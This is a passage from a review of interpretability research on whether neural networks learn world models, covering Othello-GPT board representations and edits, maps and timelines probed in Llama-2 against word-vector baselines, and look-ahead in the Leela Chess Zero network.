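In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on the threshold, Vafa and colleagues let each network play whole games but sometimes replaced its chosen move with another legal one picked at random. Without replacements, both networks produced only legal games. The championship network's share of fully legal games fell to 66% when each move had a 1% chance of replacement, and to 5% when the chance was 10%. The synthetic network's share stayed at 97% or higher even when half of the moves were replacements.

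At the 1% rate, a 60-move game has about a 45% chance of containing at least one replacement. The 34% of games that failed are therefore roughly three-quarters of those affected. A single unusual but legal move was often enough to make the championship network fail.

The experiment doesn't show why the two networks differ. The synthetic network trained on more than a hundred times as many games. Random play also covers positions that good players never reach. Vafa and colleagues found a similar advantage for random data with taxi routes. Karvonen's chess network, trained on 16 million human games, learned a board representation that could be edited, which suggests that the number of games matters. But his study didn't measure compression or distinction, so the cause of the difference remains uncertain.

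### Rare mistakes in the better network

The synthetic network also makes mistakes, more often after a pass. An Othello player with no legal move must pass, but the list of moves doesn't record passes, so the network must infer that the same player moves twice in a row. Garg found that the released network's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of all positions and in 98.67% of positions after a pass. The second figure suggests that the network usually detects the pass, because the player who passed had no legal move, and a network that predicted for that player would choose a legal move only by luck.

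Small errors add up over a whole game. Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games by sampling each move from the network's predicted probabilities, and 11.5% of the games contained at least one illegal move. Over 58 moves, that is equivalent to an error rate of about 0.2% per move. The synthetic network can have this flaw and still do well on the compression and distinction tests because those tests ignore moves with a probability below 1%.

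Cao and colleagues also studied what happens inside the network when a list contains an illegal move. They sorted violations into three classes: placing a disc on an occupied square, failing to trap any enemy disc, and making a move that only the other player could make. Given one legal and one illegal move, a linear probe rated the illegal one as more likely to be illegal 94% of the time. A probe that also had to name the type of violation was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

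Cao and colleagues then tried a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next and flags unusually small shifts. It ranked illegal moves above legal ones 68% of the time, or about 75% when applied to the features of the best autoencoder. The activations therefore contain information about legality. Cao and colleagues did not test whether changing that information changes the network's predictions, so they have not shown that the network uses it.

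### When edits to the board fail

Editing the stored board shows where the network uses it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) edited one layer at a time. They took a position with two possible moves and changed the activations after the second move to match the board that the first move would have produced. If the edit worked, the network's predictions would resemble those it makes after the first move.

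The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although linear probes read the board there with 99.5% accuracy. Edits there probably come too late, after the network has already used the board, because the rule-based units that detect legal moves are concentrated in the sixth and seventh layers. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network may rely on "surface statistics" late in the game because few moves remain, but they did not test this.

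A single-layer network predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read much of the board from it, but editing this board representation did not change the network's predictions. A four-layer network behaved like the eight-layer one.

Probes on the first layer of the eight-layer network were 90.8% accurate, and Hazineh and colleagues report similar first-layer accuracy in the smaller networks. Tracking who played where and ignoring flips already gives about 81%. So a single layer closes only about half the gap between 81% and perfect accuracy, and the one-layer network doesn't appear to use even this partial board.

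### Simpler rules, harder edits

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) kept the network's design and training fixed and changed the rules of the game. In two of their three variants, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour. One of these keeps the flips, but only 0.27 discs flip per move, compared with 2.2 in standard Othello. The other has no flips. The third variant keeps the standard rule for placing discs but removes the flips. Every game then fills the same chequerboard in a different order, so each square holds the same colour in every game.

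They changed the colour of one disc after 20 moves, in 1,000 games per variant, using three kinds of edit. Two of them follow the directions found by probes, either in one linear step or in many small nonlinear steps. For the third, they trained a separate network to convert a board into activations, and overwrote a whole layer with its output. They scored each edit with

Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

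where d_old is the distance from the network's prediction to the correct one for the original board, and d_new is the distance to the correct one for the edited board. They measured both only on squares where the edit changes which moves are legal. A score of −1 means that the edit had no effect, and +1 means that the prediction matches the new board. To count as a success, an edit had to reach at least +0.4 and also reduce the error over the whole output by a quarter.

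The first two columns of numbers below show linear probe scores. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing a square's most common contents, and 1 means it makes no errors.

| Rules | Probe on move list | Probe on activations | Linear edit | Nonlinear edit | Overwriting a layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
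| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The board is easy to decode in every variant, but edits work reliably only under the standard rules. With adjacent placement and flips, only overwriting a layer succeeds, and without flips, every method fails. The table shows one training run per variant. In repeat runs, the successes were stable, but some of the failing scores varied considerably.

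The probe scores seem less puzzling when compared with how accurately the board can be predicted from the move list alone. In standard Othello, probes on the activations close about 88% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. They close 53% of it in the variant with adjacent placement and flips, and none of it in the variant with adjacent placement and no flips. In the chequerboard variant, the baseline is already perfect. Across these four games, edits to the activations work better where the trained network's activations improve more on the baseline.

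This pattern did not hold in a second environment, where Brodjian and colleagues trained networks to predict one-dimensional images of two moving discs. Probes recovered the discs' positions far better from the activations than from the images, but edits along the probes' directions still failed.

Brodjian and colleagues explain the results by what a network must retain about the past to predict well. The smallest summary of the past that loses nothing useful for prediction is called the causal state, a term from computational mechanics, a branch of physics. Two histories share a causal state if they have the same possible futures with the same probabilities. In the chequerboard variant, the colour of a disc follows from its square, so a network can predict every future perfectly without storing colour separately. Training has not taught it how to respond to a disc of the wrong colour.

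This explanation fits the variant with adjacent placement and no flips less well. Colour still affects which moves are legal there, so a good predictor has to take it into account. But since discs never change colour, the network can look up who played on a square and doesn't need to keep an updated board. Overwriting a layer did work in this variant (Edit Index +0.86) when the conversion from board to activations was trained for one specific point in the game. This suggests that the network has usable information about the board, but in a form that changes during the game. Brodjian and colleagues point out that a failed edit along a probe's direction shows only that probing has not found a way to control the network.

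One test of this explanation changed how the moving-disc network was trained. The viewpoint now changed from frame to frame, and the network had to fix its internal state before receiving the next viewpoint, so the state had to be useful for many possible images. On the version with eight pixels per image, the Edit Index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for linear edits and from −0.07 to +0.42 for nonlinear edits. The gain disappeared when the network could access the whole history after learning the viewpoint, as the explanation predicts.

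In standard Othello, a network trained to predict one move at a time still represents discs that have no effect on which moves are legal next. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes this to two effects of training. The first is pre-caching, in which training on later moves rewards the network for preparing information early. The second is circuit sharing, in which a mechanism that tracks a disc when it matters also runs when it doesn't, because the network uses the same weights for every move. The part of the training signal that comes only from the next move instead pushes the network towards representing boards with the same legal moves in the same way.

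### One network, two sets of rules

Chawla and colleagues trained networks on two games at once. One pair combined standard Othello with the variant in which a move flips only the outermost trapped discs. Many lists of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. For these lists, the best prediction is a weighted mixture of the two sets of legal moves.

The network handled this with a single shared board representation and a small additional circuit. Part of the fourth layer marked the squares where the two games differ, and a component of the fifth layer passed the result to later computation. Before any move had revealed which game was being played, the network divided its probability about equally between moves legal only in standard Othello and moves legal only in the variant. Chawla and colleagues raised standard Othello's share from 48% to 68% by pushing the circuit in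 one direction, and cut it to 1% by pushing it in the other. Doing the same to a comparable component had no effect.

A second pair of games mixed standard Othello with a very different variant, in which trapped discs disappear and players place discs next to their own. Of 20 million random games of this variant, only about 19,500 would still be legal in standard Othello after five moves, and about 19 after ten. On longer move lists that were legal in both games, probes read the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%, so the network in effect processed these games as standard Othello. Pushing the second layer towards the variant raised accuracy on the variant's board to 77%.

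Edits worked in this variant, although it has adjacent placement like the games in which Brodjian and colleagues had trouble. The two results are compatible. Chawla and colleagues made linear edits at all eight layers, whereas Brodjian and colleagues edited only one. The networks in the MetaOthello study had also learned standard Othello. Finally, discs vanish in this variant, so a record of who played where soon becomes outdated and tracking the board is more useful.

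### Whether heuristics can amount to a world model

One of two readings of the discovery of local rules is that a collection of heuristics can be a world model if it produces an accurate state that the network then uses. Chawla and colleagues use such a definition, which does not require an explicit procedure for moving from one state to the next. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical analysis, similarly calls Othello-GPT a "compelling affirmative example" of an internal model of something external.

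According to the other reading, a real model of Othello would contain the rule for flipping discs once and apply it everywhere on the board. A collection of shortcuts might match its results on familiar games and fail on others. The unit that handles A4, B4 and C4 supports this reading because it is useless on any other line. The illegal moves in 11.5% of sampled games also support it, because a program that applied the rules exactly would never make them.

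The championship network is inconsistent and the one-layer network doesn't use its board, but neither result shows that heuristics are to blame. Lin, Singh and their colleagues found the local rules in a network trained on random games, and networks trained that way are the ones that do well on consistency tests. A network can therefore have both local rules and a nearly consistent board. The original edits also worked on boards that no legal game can produce, where memorised move sequences would be of little use.

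A general procedure can consist of local steps. An electronic circuit adds two numbers with many small logic gates, none of which performs addition on its own. A transformer with eight layers has to do much of its work in parallel, and the Othello rule has to be checked separately for every square and direction. Repeating the rule in many local versions may be close to the best such a network can do.

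The evidence favours the view that networks trained on large numbers of random games have a world model, in the sense of a stored state that drives their predictions, though not an exact copy of the rules. This is narrower than the original claim, because good predictions and a decodable board are not enough to infer such a model in a network that has fewer layers or was trained on fewer games or simpler rules. The claim that the network uses only heuristics has weaker support. Simple decision trees explain fewer than half of the units in the sixth layer well, and switching off the units they do explain usually leaves much of the behaviour intact.

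## Maps and dates in language models

Othello-GPT learned from one narrow kind of data, and researchers can compare its internal board with the true one. Language models learn from text on many subjects, so it is less clear what an internal model of their world would contain. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) used simple probes to extract a map of the world and a timeline of history from the models' activations. Later work has reproduced the probes' scores, but has also shown that much of the same information is available from counts of which words occur together. The evidence that language models use the map is still weak.

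### Reading coordinates and years from names

Gurnee and Tegmark mainly studied Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion adjustable settings. They gave the models names such as "Los Angeles", "Caspian Sea" and "Cleopatra", and saved each layer's activations at the end of the name. They then trained linear probes to predict a latitude and longitude, or a date, from those activations. The table gives the probes' R² scores on names left out of their training. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

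| Names | Number | Probe predicts | R², 7 billion | R², 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
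| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The linear probes' scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes scored only slightly higher, reaching 0.93 on world places with the largest model. Asking the model for a place's coordinates before giving its name barely changed the scores, but putting ten random word fragments before the name lowered them.

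Gurnee and Tegmark open their paper by asking whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world", and they report evidence for the second. They also write that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". Elsewhere they are more careful. They say that a map and a timeline are not a causal model of the world, and they only conjecture that the models use the map and timeline to draw inferences.

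### Leaving out whole countries

A probe's predictions can form a map even if the model has no map. Suppose that Llama-2 stored only which country each place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A latitude probe could give the French direction a weight of about 46 and the Kenyan direction a weight of about 0. It would place every French town at the latitude of central France and score well, but all the geometry would come from the coordinates used to train the probe.

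Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving all places in one country out of a probe's training data, then testing the probe on those places. For each place, they measured the fraction of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than the place itself. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. With the largest model, the error averaged 0.07 when the training data included other places in the same country and 0.16 when it did not. For US states it rose from 0.12 to 0.19, and for the boroughs of New York City from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to random. Leaving out a century of historical figures barely changed the error.

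The probes tended to put an unseen country in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model itself represents geometry. They acknowledged that the model could instead have a hierarchy of regional labels, some covering areas larger than a country.

### Space and time neurons

Neither the scores nor the results on held-out countries show that the model uses its map, so Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons with weights that point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found "space neurons" and "time neurons" with activity that tracks the location or date of many kinds of names. They called these neurons "very strong evidence" that the model has learned such features and uses them. But a neuron's activity can correlate with latitude without the model using it, so the case for use rests on two small experiments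 with the 7-billion-parameter model.

The first experiment used a neuron whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The prompts named a work and its creator and ended in "was written in 19", so the model had to supply the decade. Fixing the neuron's activity at different values changed the predicted decade for all three works tested (a song, a film and a book). This shows that the neuron can affect the predicted date, but three prompts are little evidence of how generally the model relies on it.

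In the second experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and for each listed the ten Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, all ten passages were about climate, and in seven of them the model had to predict a code from a climate classification. A neuron that detects tropical climates would correlate fairly well with latitude without representing it. For the other space neuron, the word the model had to predict was most often "Europe". Neither experiment tested whether moving a place on the model's internal map would change its answers to match.

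Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried this with GPT-Neo, a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters. They adjusted the activations for a city's name halfway through the network so that a probe would place the city closer to its true location or further from it. The model then had to name the city's country. Moving cities away from their true locations cut accuracy to almost zero, while moving them closer raised it by only 0.18 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already near its best. The 80 successive adjustments in the wrong direction may also have damaged the activations in ways unrelated to geography, so the drop is weaker evidence than it seems.

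A more specific edit moved Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. Chen and colleagues measured its effect with a separate classifier they had trained to identify a city's country from the model's last layer. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not enough to change its answer. In Othello, by contrast, editing one disc made the network's own predictions match the new board almost exactly.

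### The same map from word counts

Researchers had found geography in text long before large language models existed. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) applied latent semantic analysis to newspaper articles. This method rates words as similar if they appear in similar contexts. They used the ratings to arrange the 50 largest US cities on a plane, and these positions correlated with the cities' real longitudes and latitudes. They replicated the finding with a simpler method based on which words occur together.

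Their map showed only where cities lay relative to each other. Gatti and colleagues (2022) explain in *Spatial representations without spatial computations* that the method could not distinguish latitude from longitude, or a correct map from one with north and south reversed. Gurnee and Tegmark cited this line of work but noted that it covered at most a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They did not test word counts on the much larger datasets they used themselves.

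*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) ran that comparison for world places and historical figures. It replaced the language model's activations with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of 300 numbers computed from the words that tend to occur near it. The vector for a name is the average of its words' vectors, so no network processes the name. With the original division into training and test names, three sets of such vectors gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death.

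The words whose vectors are closest to those of the place names suggest how this works. Places further east have vectors more similar to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and places further west have vectors more similar to those of "ucla" and "purdue", the names of American universities. "Dengue" is among the words associated with southern latitudes. Together, these words narrow down the region without stating coordinates.

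Two places with the same name get the same averaged word vector. Barenholtz therefore also tested "entity vectors", which give each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, so places or people that share a name have different vectors. The table compares the methods on names that have an entity vector. The within-country column gives the correlation between predicted and true latitude after subtracting each country's average, so it measures only how well a method orders places inside a country. Pythia is another family of language models.

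| Source | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | Within-country correlation | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText word vectors | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.12 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 | 0.74 | 124 |
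| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity vectors match Pythia's R² on places and come close to Llama-2's on years of death. But their typical error on places is twice Pythia's and three times Llama-2's, a difference in precision that R² doesn't reflect. The entity vectors also have two advantages. They come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names, and they already identify the right place or person, whereas a language model has to work that out from the name. Barenholtz presents them as proof that fixed word associations can support most of the decoding, not as a fair competitor to a language model.

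### Right country, rough position

High scores on these datasets require little more than sorting names into large groups. Barenholtz calculated that predicting every place's location as the average coordinates of its country would give an R² of about 0.96. Predicting death dates from the century alone gives almost exactly 1.00, because the deaths are spread over nearly 2,800 years.

Most of the language models' advantage over word vectors comes from this sorting. Within centuries, no method's predictions correlated above 0.14 with the true years. Llama-2 orders places within countries better than word vectors do, but not well. When Barenholtz replaced each of its predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. The probe's errors about which country a place was in therefore reduced accuracy more than its detail within countries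 improved it.

Another test in the same paper is more favourable to the language models. Barenholtz removed everything from Llama-2's activations that a linear method could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the rest. Within countries, the new probe's predictions correlated with true latitude at 0.55 and longitude at 0.53, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe on the same places. Fitting the original probe probably traded accuracy within countries for accuracy in placing the countries. The correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39 after Barenholtz also removed what averaged static word vectors could predict. Llama-2's activations therefore contain more local geography than the original probe extracts, and the word vectors do not account for most of it.

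Barenholtz also left whole continents out of the probes' training data. Every method then did worse than guessing the average of the true coordinates. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This is a hard test for any linear probe, because one trained without the Americas has hardly any training examples that far west. With long periods of history left out, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for all the static vectors tested. The language models may therefore have something more like a timeline than word associations provide, though both scores are low.

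### What spelling gives away

Garg used an even simpler baseline than word vectors, the sequences of two to four characters in each name. The spelling of many names reveals their language or region, and some include the name of the region. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark had rewritten "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County", so the state's name was part of the input. The table gives the score achieved from spelling alone. It also gives the share of the possible improvement over that score that the published probes achieve, assuming the best possible score is 1.

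| Names | R² from spelling | Share recovered, 7 billion | Share recovered, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

For world and US places, the probes recover 63–77% of the headroom, so spelling alone does not explain the result. For New York City, however, spelling alone reaches 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The largest model scores 0.36, which is inside that interval, and the smallest scores 0.22, which is below it. The probes may be picking up only the boroughs and numbers that the place names often contain. The scores do not show the start of the detailed city maps that Gurnee and Tegmark suggested large enough models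 could eventually form.

These shares depend heavily on the baseline. The three sets of averaged word vectors that scored 0.50 to 0.59 on world places are a fairly weak baseline, since character sequences do slightly better at 0.61. The entity vectors are a stronger one. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 closes about half of the gap between their score and a perfect 1 for latitude ((0.89 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) = 0.48), but only a tenth of it for years of death ((0.82 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.10).

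### Why word counts produce maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why maps and timelines appear in vectors learned from text. They start from how often two words, i and j, occur near each other. If the words were unrelated, the probability of finding them together, P(i, j), would be the product of their separate probabilities, P(i)P(j). For places and dates, Karkada and colleagues assume that

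P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(d)

where d is the distance between the two places or dates and C(d) is a factor that depends on nothing else. Two years a decade apart would then have the same factor in any century. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry and find that it describes real text well. For months and historical years, the association between two words falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them.

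Algorithms that learn word vectors in effect compress a large table of these associations by keeping its strongest patterns. When the associations depend only on distance, the strongest patterns are waves across the map or timeline, and slower waves are stronger. For historical years, the slowest wave rises through most of the period, so it puts most years roughly in order. Faster waves add detail, and a weighted sum of enough waves comes close to a straight line, which is why a linear probe can recover the year. Months form a circle instead, because January follows December.

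The theory also predicts that the squared error of a probe using the r strongest patterns falls at least as fast as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, once r is large. Karkada and colleagues confirmed the prediction for calendar years, using word vectors trained on Wikipedia. For the 48 contiguous US states, they calculated the patterns that would arise if the association between states depended only on distance. Word vectors and the internal representations of a large language model both showed similar patterns.

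Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from their Wikipedia counts, and the vectors for the months still formed a circle in the correct order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" appear more often with some months than with others, and these associations are enough to recover the order. Karkada and colleagues expect the same to hold for geography, where many words besides place names are associated with a region.

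They derived their theory for word vectors, which ignore context, whereas language models also use the surrounding text. For instance, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the model's representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer. Still, if the statistics of text produce maps and timelines, almost any model trained on enough text should contain them. Finding a map or timeline in a model is then poor evidence that it has learned anything beyond those statistics.

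The original interpretation remains in use. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) recover chronological and geographic order from the output vectors of commercial models and present this as another sign of "coherent and grounded representations". Their control for the time axis, which uses randomly chosen example texts, rules out an artifact of the method but not the possibility that word associations explain the chronological order.

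### When a map of text is a map of the world

One reply to Barenholtz is that a map learned from co-occurrence is still a map. A cartographer who works only from travellers' reports still produces a map of the country. The networks trained on Othello also learned the board only from statistical patterns in lists of moves. Gatti and colleagues argue that even a geographical map requires no spatial computation. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth, a place that exists only in writing and drawings.

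The reply is right that a statistical origin does not disqualify a representation. But the reply undermines the original argument, which used the map as evidence against "superficial statistics". If the statistics of text contain a map, a model could acquire the map by learning those statistics. Barenholtz accepts that language models may have internal models of the world and claims only that decoding accuracy cannot settle whether they do.

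Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, offers a way to decide between the two readings. Similarities of structure are easy to find, so a resemblance between activations and the world is not enough to show that the model represents the world. The model's computation must also respond to the relations in question, such as the distance between its activations for two places, and its success at a task must depend on how well those relations match the world, not just the text.

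The second condition is difficult to meet for a model trained only to predict text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it. "Warsaw" would then be the wrong answer but still the most likely next word. Prediction training rewards the likely word whether or not it is correct. The Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark studied were trained only in this way. Williams still considers it a serious possibility that models trained on text represent the world.

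An intervention could test more directly whether a model uses a map or only associations. An experimenter could shift a city's internal coordinates by a few hundred kilometres, then ask the model for the city's distance from other cities, its nearest neighbour and the direction to the coast. If the model uses a map, all these answers should change to fit the new position, while the city's language and currency stay the same. If it has only associations, the edit should bring in the whole vocabulary of the new region, or change the answers in ways that fit no single location. Barenholtz suggests another test, using places whose described location conflicts with what their names and neighbouring words imply.

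The closest existing experiment concerns imaginary scenes, not geography. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) identified directions in a model's activations that correspond to the positions of objects in a described scene. Pushing the activations along those directions changed the model's answers as intended in 446 of 600 cases. The edits always worked for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% of the time for "behind". Because they acted at the last token before the answer, some may have made a particular word more likely without changing the object's position in the model's representation of the scene. Asking several different questions after a single edit would distinguish these possibilities, for both imaginary scenes and real maps.

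## Chess: look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

The boards, maps and timelines in the earlier cases describe a present state or fixed facts, whereas look-ahead concerns future states. The best-known evidence comes from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues reported that Leela's neural network represents moves it would play later in the game, and that these representations affect its choice of the current move. Two follow-up studies reproduced the effect, but also showed that it depends heavily on the type of position and that the network sometimes computes a winning line and then plays a different move.

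### A chess network without search

Leela normally combines a neural network with a tree search, which tries out many sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. Given a single position, the network assigns a probability to each legal move, and these probabilities are called its policy. Any look-ahead must therefore happen inside the network, during one pass through its 15 layers. A bot that used a slightly smaller version of the network, without search, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

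Look-ahead would have helped the network in training, which rewarded it for matching the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela. The network is also convenient to study because it is a transformer with one position for each of the 64 squares. It receives the board directly, whereas Karvonen's chess networks had to reconstruct the board from the text of the moves. Its final score for a move depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would likewise store future moves on the squares involved in them.

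In these studies, a "move" is one turn by one player. The first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move.

### Puzzles that simple rules do not solve

Many chess positions need no look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues searched for positions that were likely to need it. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, in each of which only one move wins, and applied three filters:

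- A much weaker network, with 390,000 adjustable settings against Leela's 109 million, had to give each of the player's moves in the solution a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weaker network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained after filtering. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The filters favoured sacrifices like this one. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones.

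### Three lines of evidence

The first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues altered the board by adding or removing a pawn or by moving another piece. To target features that simple rules tend to miss, they chose an alteration that made the winning move bad by Leela's evaluation but barely changed the weaker network's output. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board.

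They measured the effect as a drop in the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In layer 10, overwriting the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average. This comparison left out the altered square and the first move's landing square, which were bound to matter. In the example, the activations on h4, an empty square, have an unusually large effect on whether the network moves its knight to g6.

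The second experiment looked at how this information reaches the first move. Leela is a transformer, so it passes information between squares through attention heads. Each head has 4,096 entries, one for every ordered pair of squares, which set how much information one square takes from another. One head in layer 12, L12H12, stood out. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest entry carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

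Jenner and colleagues cut this link by setting the entry to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention entries, so such a large effect from one of them is striking.

Jenner and colleagues also looked for heads that compute the consequences of a future move. Some heads link squares in the way a particular piece moves, such as the 29 "rook heads" that link squares along rows and columns. For puzzles with solutions longer than three moves, they blocked the information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in heads that match the piece making that move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking this information in heads for other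 pieces, or blocking information from a random square instead, had little effect.

The third experiment used a probe to predict the third move. Given the square where the first move lands, the probe scores every square y on the board as a candidate for the third move's landing square:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_first) + c

Here h_y and h_first are the activations at the two squares, and U, V and c are parameters that the probe learns. The formula compares the two squares the way an attention head does. After layer 12, the probe predicted the correct landing square 92% of the time. On a network with random weights, its accuracy was only 15%, so the probe was not finding the move by itself. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes from.

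The probe result is the weakest of the three, since it shows only that the third move is decodable. The two interventions show that the network uses information stored on the third move's square. Jenner and colleagues acknowledged that they had no precise description of the algorithm. They had followed only one line of play in each puzzle and had not tested whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. Their positions were unusually hard, and chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks do. The effects were also much weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, cutting the single link in L12H12 did less than cutting all the others.

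### Further ahead, but only in some positions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to the same network, using puzzles with solutions of up to seven moves. It sorted the puzzles by which squares the moves land on. In the pattern 112, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice on g6. In 123, all three land on different squares.

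The network represents moves beyond the third, but less and less clearly. Overwriting the fifth move's landing square lowered the probability of the correct first move in most types of five-move puzzle. Probes also predicted the seventh move, the player's fourth, better than probes on a random network did, but their accuracy was low. Cruz places the limit of the network's look-ahead near the seventh move.

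The strength of the effect depends on which moves land on the same square. A later move by the player matters most if the opponent has just captured on the square where the player last moved, and the player now moves somewhere else. It matters less if all three moves land on different squares, and hardly at all if the player moves to the square where the opponent has just moved. The same rule appears to hold for moves one to three, three to five and five to seven, so the network may reuse one mechanism at several distances.

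L12H12 is also specialised, with its strongest effect in the pattern 112, especially when checkmate is near. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, is more active in longer puzzles without checkmate. Patching individual heads had little effect in the patterns 122 and 123, so the best-studied part of the mechanism covers only some of the positions in which the network plays well.

Cruz also examined whether Leela searches, using 609 puzzles that each had two almost equally good first moves. Leela gave each move a probability of around one half, and the two moves had follow-ups on different squares. Disturbing the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines at once.

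This shows that future moves from both lines affect the choice. It is weaker evidence that the network compares where the two lines lead. Move probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that weakens one of two equal candidates makes the other more likely. Two separate computations, each supporting its own first move, would therefore produce the same result as a comparison.

A more basic doubt is whether the network computes future positions. It might instead have learned that a knight check on g6 is good whenever a rook can reach h4 and the black king is short of squares. Overwriting h4 would disturb that pattern too, because it involves h4. Cruz writes that his results can't settle whether the network is planning or doing "sophisticated pattern matching". The piece-head experiment counts somewhat against the simplest version of the pattern-matching explanation, because the network appears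 to use what a rook could do from a square no rook has reached yet. But the same heads probably also have simpler uses, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge. A pattern that applies unchanged at several points in a sequence is also close to what many people would call look-ahead.

### Reading a move from every layer

Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solves in their main experiments, so the results couldn't show how often the network finds a winning line but fails to play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) investigated this in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* by reading out a policy at every layer. A revised version from late 2026 added most of the experiments described below.

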